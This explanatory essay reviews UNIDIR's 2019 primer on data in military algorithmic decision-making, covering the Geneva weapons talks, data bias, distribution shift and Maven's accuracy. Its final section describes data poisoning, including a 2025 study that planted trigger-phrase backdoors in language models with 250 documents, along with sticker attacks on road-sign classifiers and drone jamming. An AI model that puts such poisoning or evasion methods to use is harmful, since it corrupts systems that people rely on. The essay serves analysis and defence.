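# UNIDIR's 2019 Primer "The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making"

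## What the primer is and the weapons talks it addressed

*The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2019), by Lydia Kostopoulos, is a roughly 13-page introduction to the data that military software learns from and processes. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute in Geneva, published it for policymakers without a technical background. Kostopoulos is a consultant on technology and national security who formerly directed strategic engagement at a college of the US National Defense University. Her main criticism is that international discussion of military machine learning had focused much more on algorithms, the procedures that turn an input into a decision, than on data.

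The introduction contains that complaint and a warning drawn from civilian policing. The longest part then describes the four stages of a "data chain": creation, collection, organization and use. A shorter part covers how an enemy might corrupt or steal data or block access to them, and the final page lists five questions for policymakers.

### Why a learning system needs data twice

Machine learning is a way to make software without writing all its rules by hand. In *Predicting Enemies*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2018) gives the example of a program that reads handwritten numbers. Its developers start with training data, a large set of samples labeled with the correct answers. The program guesses, the developers' procedure measures the error, and the program adjusts the weight it gives to different features of the image. After enough rounds, errors become rare, even on new samples.

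Once in use, the program gets a new image without an answer and uses the weights from training to turn that image into a number. Data therefore enter at two points, during training and during use, and can cause errors at either. If nobody in the training set wrote a seven with a bar through it, the program may misread barred sevens from then on, even in clean scans. Even a well-trained program may misread a page if the scanner is dirty. Likewise, a military system that searches drone video for vehicles needs old footage to learn what a vehicle looks like and live footage to search.

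Kostopoulos says in a footnote that autonomy does not have to involve machine learning. This is right, since a weapon that fires at anything above a fixed temperature follows a rule that someone wrote. The footnote also says that machine learning "always requires big data", which is too strong. Deeks expects that a military wanting to predict which detainees are dangerous would often have to build its algorithm from a fairly modest set of records. It could do so, but the predictions would probably be less reliable.

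### The Geneva talks in 2019

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps, though states had not settled on a definition. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's Stockholm International Peace Research Institute review of the 2019 talks, describes general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum and that the functions of concern are selecting and engaging targets. Then, at a session in August, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS.

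States hold these discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons thought to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. The talks began informally in 2014. In 2016 the treaty's members created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Every CCW state may attend, as may observer states, international organizations and campaign groups. The group's task was to explore the subject and agree on possible recommendations, but it has no power to make law.

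The GGE decides by consensus, so it adopts a text only if no state objects. In 2019, for example, most delegations spoke of the need for "human control" over weapons, but the United States preferred "human judgement", and at its insistence the final report dropped "human control" as a standalone term. A GGE report is therefore a poor guide to what most states think, and delegations may have discussed subjects that it omits.

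Much of the discussion concerned international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The two most relevant rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both rules require judgements about facts, such as what the object on the screen is, who else is in the building, and what destroying the target would achieve. Kostopoulos connects data to the law through these judgements, since an algorithm that helps with them can only work from the data it has.

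The GGE met twice in 2019, from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. It was allotted seven days (UN Geneva, 2019), and the chair added three days of informal sessions, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. The main product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's members adopted that November. According to these principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should assess and reduce risks when designing and testing weapons. The list created no new legal obligations. Ten of the principles dated from 2018, when the group had labelled them "possible", and the one new principle concerned human-machine interaction. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that a year's work had added only one paragraph.

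The states remained split on the larger question of whether new rules were needed. Some wanted a binding treaty, some wanted a political declaration, and others thought existing law was sufficient. However, the group agreed on a new two-year mandate, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, expected to serve as a basis for work on a "normative and operational framework".

Kostopoulos offers no count or citation for the claim that these talks neglected data. Delegations did raise the subject in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), written by the chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. One paragraph concerns the possibility that data sets behind weapons software might reduce, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias, with consequences for compliance with IHL. Another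 mentions bias in "underlying algorithms and data". One guiding principle also mentions data spoofing.

That is not much in a summary of more than thirty paragraphs, and none of the five substantive agenda items was about data. Where Gjorgjinski set out what commanders need to understand before they use a weapon, he listed the machine, the algorithms and the operational environment, but not the data. The group's agreed report kept a reference to possible bias in data sets but dropped the earlier wording on gender and race, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a civil society newsletter on the talks.

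So Kostopoulos was right about the balance of attention, but states had not ignored data. Their discussions of data had mostly been about bias, a narrower subject than hers.

### The primer's date and standing

UNIDIR's publication list dates the primer to 2 August 2019, 18 days before the GGE's second session opened, so it could have reached delegates in time. The remarks on bias are not evidence that it influenced any of them, because Gjorgjinski did not record at which session delegations made those remarks, and UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) had already presented the subject to them.

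Kostopoulos also wrote for readers outside the CCW, and she addresses her closing questions to people considering military uses of AI, including those in the talks on LAWS. She covers decision-support tools, which analyse data and advise a human who still makes the decision, and mentions logistics, administration and intelligence work alongside targeting. Much of this falls outside the GGE's subject. For example, a program that recommends a target to an officer is not a LAWS under the rough definition above, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. But misleading data can affect such a program and a LAWS in much the same way, which is a fair reason to treat the two together.

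The primer has the UN's name on its cover but no official standing. According to a note inside, the author is solely responsible for the views, which may not reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. The money came from the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland through their support for the Security and Technology Programme, which UNIDIR had launched that January. UNIDIR is normally funded this way. In a United Nations (2019) report, its director put the contribution from the UN's regular budget at $271,900 for 2018, or 6 per cent of that year's funds, excluding pledges for later years. Nearly all the rest came from voluntary contributions, most of which donors had earmarked for particular programmes.

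Unlike the papers in UNIDIR's numbered series on "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies", the 2019 primer has no number. Kostopoulos cites the series' 2018 paper on bias (No. 9) twice for background and its 2016 paper on accidents and unintentional risk (No. 5) once, in a footnote that refers readers to it for more detail on autonomous weapons. She does not present the primer as a sequel to either.

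The primer filled a gap in UNIDIR's own work. UNIDIR's 2021 list of its research on the subject includes nine papers from 2014 to 2018, on topics including human control, ethics, weapons at sea, accidents, definitions, cyber operations, artificial intelligence and bias. None takes data as its main subject, so the institute, which briefed diplomats, had itself been thinking more about algorithms than data.

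### The warning from policing

Kostopoulos's main civilian example is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who is likely to commit them. Courts use related programs to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She worries that historical records carry past discrimination into new decisions.

Deeks illustrates this with a program for bail decisions that counts a person's previous arrests. If the police in one neighbourhood arrest black men more often than other people who do the same things, the program will rate black men as more likely to reoffend, even if they are not. The code may have no mistakes and every recorded arrest may have taken place, but the program treats a record of police actions as a record of what suspects did.

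Kostopoulos does not mention the dispute over how badly real programs suffer from this. Deeks cites an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into COMPAS, a widely discussed program for scoring defendants. It found that COMPAS was especially likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future criminals. Deeks also cites the company behind COMPAS and a group of researchers, who rejected that analysis. The dispute makes COMPAS weaker evidence than it may look, though the mechanism is clear enough without it.

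Deeks herself drew the comparison between police and armies. Armies also have to decide whom to detain and where to patrol, and the United States detained at least 150,000 people in its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. She had found no evidence that the US military was studying police algorithms, but she expected it to adopt something similar. She repeated the comparison in *Detaining by algorithm* (Deeks 2019), a post published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog the day the GGE's March session opened.

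If anything, the data problem should be worse in war. Researchers who built a bail algorithm for New York City had records on more than 500,000 defendants and could test it on another 200,000 cases. An army arriving in a foreign country has no comparable records. It may also misunderstand the data it does have. Many men carry weapons in places such as Afghanistan or Yemen, so owning one is a weak sign of danger there, and a programmer who did not know this could build a system that treats it as a strong one. Deeks still thinks careful use of such tools might lead to better decisions about whom to release.

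Deeks's remedy is for militaries to be "transparent about how, when, why, and on what legal basis" they use predictive algorithms. Kostopoulos quotes the line approvingly and attributes it to "some analysts", though she cites only Deeks. Deeks appeals largely to militaries' self-interest, arguing that an army that explains itself early gets advice from allies and outside scientists, has a chance to shape the law, and meets less suspicion from legislators, courts and campaigners.

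Deeks's proposal concerns software that makes recommendations to US officers, and she states outright that her article is not about greater autonomy in weapons. In the primer, Kostopoulos brings the proposal into a discussion that includes such weapons, but does not argue for extending it to them.

The other limit concerns data. Deeks accepts that armies will keep the contents of their algorithms secret, and that outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether the training data were biased or good enough. She asks for a public account of the standards and tests an army applies to its data. That would be useful, but outsiders still couldn't see the data themselves. Kostopoulos seems unsure how far to press the point. On her last page, she turns the recommendation into a question, asking how militaries could be more open about their use of data and predictive analytics, and whether such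 openness is desirable.

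## How data shape a military decision, and how they go wrong without an enemy

Kostopoulos follows data through creation, collection, organization and use, and notes that people or machines can do the work at every stage. Her account is general, so this section uses an invented example. An army puts a thermal camera on a drone and wants software to flag military vehicles for an officer, who then decides whether to attack. The example has parallels in accounts of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on it in 2026.

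### From heat to a box on a screen

A thermal camera creates data by turning the infrared radiation that objects give off into an image of warmer and cooler areas. Engineers choose the camera and mission planners choose where it flies, but the camera then produces the data on its own. The image shows only heat. A truck that has stood overnight may be barely warmer than the road, and something harmless may look as warm as a target. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people.

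Other sensors can catch some of these mistakes. Kostopoulos's table of detection methods includes microphones, instruments that pick up ground vibrations, and radar, which sends out radio waves and reads the reflections. A parked truck with a cold engine still reflects these waves. Her second table covers signals intelligence, which picks up emissions such as mobile phone traffic, and measurement and signature intelligence (the primer gets the name slightly wrong). The latter combines heat, light, radio and sound, and can reveal tank tracks or mass graves from changes in the terrain. But a radio signal near the truck shows only that somebody is transmitting, not that the truck is military.

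At the collection stage, a person or a program decides which recordings to keep, and these may poorly represent what the sensors saw. The Maven team had access to several years of old drone video, Manson told The Wire China, but it was stored in cupboards and didn't work with current systems, so the team had to get other groups' permission to collect new footage. The US Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Early footage also came mostly from the Middle East and Somalia, where the drones were flying. In the thermal example, an army that has spent ten years in a desert will have many pictures of trucks on hot sand.

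Someone must then organize the images, which for a learning system mostly means labelling them. An annotator draws a box around a shape and types "armoured vehicle" or "truck", and the result is training data. The software cannot detect a wrong label, so it learns the mistake too. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got frustrated and wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

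The trained software receives live images and shows the officer what it detects. Maven's current interface marks a possible target with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The user can select the target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. How the software displays detections also matters. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that early detections flickered because the software analyzed each video frame separately. The team also had to choose between outlining a person with a box and covering them with a blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder.

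Kostopoulos writes that humans currently play their largest role at this last stage, but even here they may contribute little. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports that large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and Manson argues that the pace is making people less able to cross-check.

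A learning system needs data both for training and in use, so data pass along the chain twice, although Kostopoulos describes it as if they passed once. First, old footage becomes training data, and later, live images become detections. If the cameras, places or people differ between the two passes, the system can fail even when each pass is sound on its own.

### Human shortcuts and biased data

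Kostopoulos lists four mental shortcuts that can affect how people handle data. She gives a military example of each, though some examples have more to do with data than others. She accepts that shortcuts are natural and often useful when there is too much or too little information.

The clearest example is confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what you already believe. Somebody tells an analyst that certain air manoeuvres are a form of deception, and the analyst labels all of them as deception, although pilots sometimes fly them for other reasons. A system trained on those labels will repeat the error. It is doubtful that this is really confirmation bias, since the analyst may simply have believed a bad instruction, but the effect on the data is the same.

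The bandwagon effect is the tendency to believe something because others do. Kostopoulos's example is software that scans social media for signs of conflict and relies on stories that went viral on reputable news channels, because somebody gave those channels high trust values. Likes and comments may make a claim look even more trustworthy. This is also bias in data, and it can happen even if nobody on the project has this tendency, because the software uses popularity as a measure of truth.

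Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first information received. Data scientists whose first military data come from electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, may give signals data too much weight when they later work on land, sea or air operations. Every record could be accurate, because the bias is in how the scientists weight the data. It becomes part of the system only if they build that preference into it.

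The weakest example illustrates the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. An analyst judges the intention behind a military escalation from something she heard in a recent briefing. Her bias would become a bias in data if someone recorded her judgement and trained a system on it, but Kostopoulos does not discuss that step.

She calls for concrete ways to reduce these biases but offers none. UNIDIR's 2018 primer on algorithmic bias is more practical because it sorts biases by where they enter a system, which suggests who could fix them. It uses "bias" neutrally to mean a deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal, so a system can meet one standard and fail another. The table applies the primer's five sources of bias to the thermal camera.

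| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples do not match the intended conditions | The army plans to fight in snow but trains the software on desert footage |
| Focus | The system uses information it should not use | It counts a mosque nearby as a sign that a vehicle is military |
| Processing | The algorithm skews the data, sometimes on purpose to offset another bias | With few images to learn from, it assumes that one vehicle in five is military |
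| Transfer context | People use the system outside its intended conditions | Software built for open desert goes to a city |
| Interpretation | People misread the output | The box means "warm vehicle" and the officer reads "enemy" |

In these terms, the wrongly coded manoeuvres are a training-data bias, and the trust in viral news is closer to a problem of focus. UNIDIR's own example of misreading is a weapon that fires at ships crossing a boundary, used by a commander who thinks it tells friendly ships from hostile ones. It will fire at friendly ships that cross the boundary, but not at hostile ships just outside it.

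Whether a failure is training-data bias or transfer bias depends on what the army intended the software for. Software trained on desert images may fail in snow. That is training-data bias if the army ordered the software for winter use, and transfer bias if it did not and a commander misused it, even though the images and the errors could be identical in both cases.

The 2018 paper also explains how machine learning can work without the big data that Kostopoulos, in a footnote, says it requires. There is a trade-off between the size and quality of the training data, the assumptions in the algorithm, and the accuracy of the result. A developer with few thermal images can still train a classifier by assuming, for example, that a vehicle's engine is hot and at one end. A small set may be enough if the assumptions are right, but wrong assumptions will bias the system even if nothing else is wrong.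 Maven's vision software needed more data, but *Point, click, destroy* puts the requirement for a single algorithm at perhaps 10,000 labelled images, which would fit on a laptop.

### When the field differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train and test a system and the data the system processes in use. Kostopoulos does not discuss it in the primer. Her closest remark is that data integrity is not enough without context. UNIDIR's 2018 paper, which she cites, had already described "training–deployment mismatches" and noted that even a difference in soil could degrade a weapon's perception.

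The omission is serious because the Primer's standard for good data would not catch the problem. The Primer defines data integrity as accuracy, completeness, consistency and safety from outside manipulation. A set of desert images can meet all four criteria, because it is incomplete only for places where the drone has not yet been used.

In symbols, distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_field(x, y)

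Here x is what the system receives, such as a thermal image, and y is the right answer, such as "military vehicle". P(x, y) is the probability of each combination of the two. It can change in two ways, because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image. Snow mainly changes P(x), the probability of each kind of image. P(y | x) can change even when the images look the same. If pickup trucks carried fighters in the last war but carry farmers in this one, the right answers have changed, and more pictures of pickups will not help unless someone labels them for the current war.

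An invented example shows how a test can hide the problem. A classifier is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in snow. Its developers test it on 1,000 images, of which 980 show clear weather and 20 show snow:

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%

The army then takes it on a campaign where half the images show snow:

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 67.5%

The software is the same in both cases. It made 61 mistakes on the test, only 12 of them in snow, so its weakness in snow barely affected the overall score. A tester who reported the snow results separately would have seen the weakness at once, because the software got only 8 of 20 right.

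Two years after the primer, UNIDIR took up such problems at length. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) examines how data cause autonomous military systems to fail. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists four of the most common problems: data can be incomplete, low in quality, false, or different from the data on which developers built the system. A thermal image is incomplete if smoke hides half the truck, and low in quality if vibration blurs it. It is false if a heater looks like an engine, whether by chance or because an enemy put it there. A mismatch with the training data is harder to spot, because an image can be complete, sharp and genuine and still be unlike anything in that data.

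Holland Michel argues that these failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Developers build and test a system on a limited sample, and a battlefield will always vary more than that sample. Some inputs will therefore fall outside it, and the system will get some of those wrong, but nobody can list them beforehand. The report's title refers to this situation, in which people know that failures will happen but not which ones. In a 2021 UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" in this respect.

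It is hard to dispute that failures will come, but the claim that nobody can anticipate them is too broad, because some are easy to foresee. Popular Science distinguishes between errors that testing has revealed and those it has missed. If a test shows that a camera mistakes trees for people, soldiers know to watch for that error. They have no warning if the cause is a cluster of radiators and no test included radiators. Snow is a foreseeable problem, since anyone preparing software for a northern winter can think of it. Holland Michel's argument is strongest for the failures that remain after careful testing, and it should not be used to excuse tests that left out the weather.

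### What happened outside the test set

The US Air Force saw a small example of this in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but gave its answers with 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data.

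This was one official's account of one experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the problem. The false confidence is the more useful finding. Software's confidence estimates also depend on its training data, so they are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where an officer would most want a warning. More data would help, but armies cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle the way car companies can photograph pedestrians, so developers often use artificial images instead.

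According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Manson later reported that the algorithms worked fairly well in desert, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognize objects in snow. They also could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing damage.

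The Ukrainian case also shows that retraining can help. After detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%, the Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and asked their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores eventually recovered. By May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day, Kraus writes. But long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. An army that needs the software in the first week of a war may not have time for several rounds of retraining.

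These figures are rough. There is no definition of "accurate" in accounts of them, and it could mean finding most of the tanks or being right about most of the boxes. Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure for analysts. Most of the detail comes from one reporter's interviews with insiders. Still, the scores dropped sharply in several places and improved with new local data, as one would expect if distribution shift was the main cause.

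The figures are also old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. Recent accounts are less precise. From 2023 the Pentagon collected huge numbers of images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. Efforts to put target recognition on drones have not succeeded, which she attributes partly to late deliveries and partly to software that is difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

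Not every error results from distribution shift. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, lists missed detections among the main types of self-driving car crash in San Francisco, where companies have done most of their development.

### Who answers for the data

Many people handle the data, and Kostopoulos warns that responsibility for a bad result can be spread so widely that nobody can be held to account. She calls this "distributed responsibility", a term she takes from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. She suggests that more transparency along the data chain could improve oversight.

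Recording when data were last checked would probably help with some failures. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported in March that sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. Members of Congress had asked whether Maven helped pick the target and whether a person had checked it, and were still waiting for an official explanation. If the preliminary account is right, the failure was that a record had not been kept up to date. With a log of who last checked each record, and when, planners could have noticed the problem before the strike, and investigators could trace it more easily afterwards.

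Openness would help less with the thermal camera in snow. UNIDIR's 2018 primer divides responsibility for bias among developers, the agencies that buy a system, regulators and testers, and the people who deploy it. Suppose the developers used the images they had, the buyers never asked about snow, the testers honestly reported a score of 93.9%, and the commander relied on it. A complete record would show what each of them did, but each could still blame the others. They would also need a rule, set in advance, about whose job it was to ask about snow. The 2018 primer comes closer to this when it says that buyers can require developers to give precise details of the training data and the intended conditions of use. A commander who then uses the system outside those conditions has a harder time blaming the developers.

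Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox about technical faults that nobody could have predicted individually. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for such a fault, yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, says that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". That is fair only if the commander had the means to judge the risk. Test results broken down by terrain and weather, with a list of the conditions nobody tested, would be more useful for this than a single accuracy score.

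## How an enemy can attack the data

Kostopoulos describes three ways to attack data. Data poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, denial of data keeps information from the people and machines that need it, and espionage steals it. One of her examples of poisoning is really evasion, which means altering a trained system's input so that it makes a mistake. The table lists evasion separately and applies each attack to the drone with a thermal camera.

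| Attack | What the enemy touches | When | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training images or their labels | Before the software is finished | Poor results throughout, or normal results with a few errors of the enemy's choosing |
| Evasion | The vehicle or its surroundings | In use | A clear image with a wrong or missing box |
| Denial by jamming | The drone's radio or satellite signal | In use | A blank screen, or a drone that has lost its position |
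| Denial by spoofing | The same signal, with a false one in its place | In use | A plausible but false position |
| Espionage | Nothing, since the enemy only copies the data | At any time | Nothing |

### False labels

In Kostopoulos's most alarming example, an enemy breaks into a store of labelled images and marks ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. The images would be genuine, but software trained on them would learn the wrong labels, and the officer would see the same box around an ambulance as around a tank.

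Testing might catch this. If the software has learned that all ambulances are targets, it will fail any test that includes correctly labelled ambulances. But developers often take the test images from the same collection as the training images, and if an enemy changed the labels in both sets, the software would pass. The test set therefore needs separate protection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse at everything from poisoning that changes its answers in a few chosen cases. Developers can usually detect the first kind by monitoring accuracy. The second kind is harder to find because it barely affects overall accuracy, for the same reason that the weakness in snow barely affected it in the earlier example.

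Kostopoulos also imagines a cyberattack that changes the heat threshold at which a weapon fires. She groups this with attacks on labels, but the threshold may be a setting in the finished weapon. In that case, clean training data would not protect it, though ordinary computer security might.

### How much poison it takes

Kostopoulos cites Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) for her definition of poisoning. The paper models a contest in which an attacker adds false examples to a training set, and a defender deletes suspicious ones and trains a simple classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the classifier's error rate from 12% to 23%.

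Two sets of images held up much better. One contained handwritten ones and sevens, and the other contained dogs and fish. One of the defender's filters kept an example x with label y only if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Here μ_y is the average of the genuine examples with that label, and r_y is the greatest distance from that average that the defender allows. With ideal filters, the error stayed at or below 4% against every attack the researchers tried, even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data.

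However, a real defender does not know the true average and has to estimate it from data that may already be poisoned. In that case, poisoning 30% of the data raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%. Both image sets remained resilient when 5% or less of the data was poisoned. An army that wants to clean its data therefore needs some images whose origin it trusts to compare the others with.

Later work found that some attacks need far less. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of a large language model's training text, which would be an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters,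 the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, a hidden response called a backdoor.

For models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

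The 3% and 0.00016% figures measure different things, because the 2017 attack made a classifier worse overall, while the 2025 attack planted a backdoor, a single response triggered by one phrase. The backdoor is probably the greater worry for a buyer, since tests that leave out the trigger won't reveal it. But Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, and did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

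This mechanism applies to weapons too, because researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers since 2017. Some used a small patch in the picture as the trigger, and others used real objects such as sunglasses, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The figure of 250 is harder to apply. Anyone can put text on the public web, where language models get much of their training data, but a Maven algorithm might learn from 10,000 labelled images that the military collected itself. In that set, 250 images would be 2.5%, and an enemy would first have to infiltrate the military or one of its suppliers to plant them.

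Kostopoulos expects enemies to target defence contractors and military research organizations as well as armies. Her warning is important for Maven because outside companies have done much of its labelling. Souly and colleagues also mention that an adversary could infiltrate contractors who supply training data, though they note that the practicality of this is less studied. Their results are more relevant to the language models that Maven now uses, if the developers trained those models on web text.

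### The stop sign

Kostopoulos's example of poisoning at the collection stage is a stop sign with stickers on it. It comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built two road sign classifiers. One covered 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of ordinary test images. The other covered German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was right on 95.7%. The researchers then computed patterns of black and white stickers that would make each classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

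The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The American classifier labeled the sign as a 45 mph limit in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the tested video frames. It made no mistakes on a stop sign without stickers. The German classifier labeled the altered sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the tested frames.

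Kostopoulos describes this as a test of a neural network "for autonomous vehicles", which makes it sound more like a test on a real car than it was. The researchers had built the classifiers themselves and had full access to them. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand, so the software didn't have to find the sign in a street scene. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images classified as the intended speed limit fell to 70% and 60%, but the classifiers still failed to recognize the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases.

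Vassilev and colleagues list the study under evasion, their category for attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model. They class attacks during training as poisoning, but these classifiers had already been trained and nobody touched their training data.

Poisoning and evasion need different defences. Even if an army secured its database perfectly and checked every label, the stickers on the stop sign would still work, because the enemy never touches the database. A policymaker who mistook the stop sign for a case of poisoning might pay for data security and think the problem was solved. One of the better defences against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with correct labels to the training set. This usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, and Vassilev and colleagues regard evasion as an unsolved problem.

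Kostopoulos's choice is partly excusable, because evasion can lead to poisoning. If an army collects footage of enemy decoys, labels them as real tanks and retrains its software on that footage, the decoys have poisoned its training data. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new data. The overnight retraining that helped Maven in Ukraine could therefore also give an enemy a chance to poison its data.

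Commercial products have proved harder to fool than laboratory classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods of hiding signs, including the one from the stop-sign study, on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 failed completely and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

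One likely reason is that these cars' software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so stickers meant to hide a sign have to work every time the software checks. Suppose an attack fools the software with probability p at each of n independent checks. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is pⁿ, while the chance of making the software detect a false sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten checks, stickers that work 85% of the time hide the sign in about 20% of drives, while a fake sign that works 15% of the time succeeds in about 80%. These figures are invented and real checks are not independent, so they only show the direction of the effect. If targeting software keeps its detections in memory in a similar way, hiding a tank will be harder than laboratory results suggest, and making the software detect a false one will be easier.

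### Jamming and spoofing

There is plenty of evidence of data denial in current wars. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that both Russia and Ukraine use electronic warfare against drones. They visited an antenna near the Belarusian border that helps protect Kyiv.

Each side adapts to the other. Russia has fitted larger antennas to its Shahed attack drones, and Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each one, according to officials and experts cited in Livingstone's *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (2026). In Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026), a Ukrainian defence adviser warns that some Russian drones can also navigate by stored images of the terrain.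 This makes them less dependent on satellite signals but presumably more dependent on the ground still looking like the images, so snow could again be a problem.

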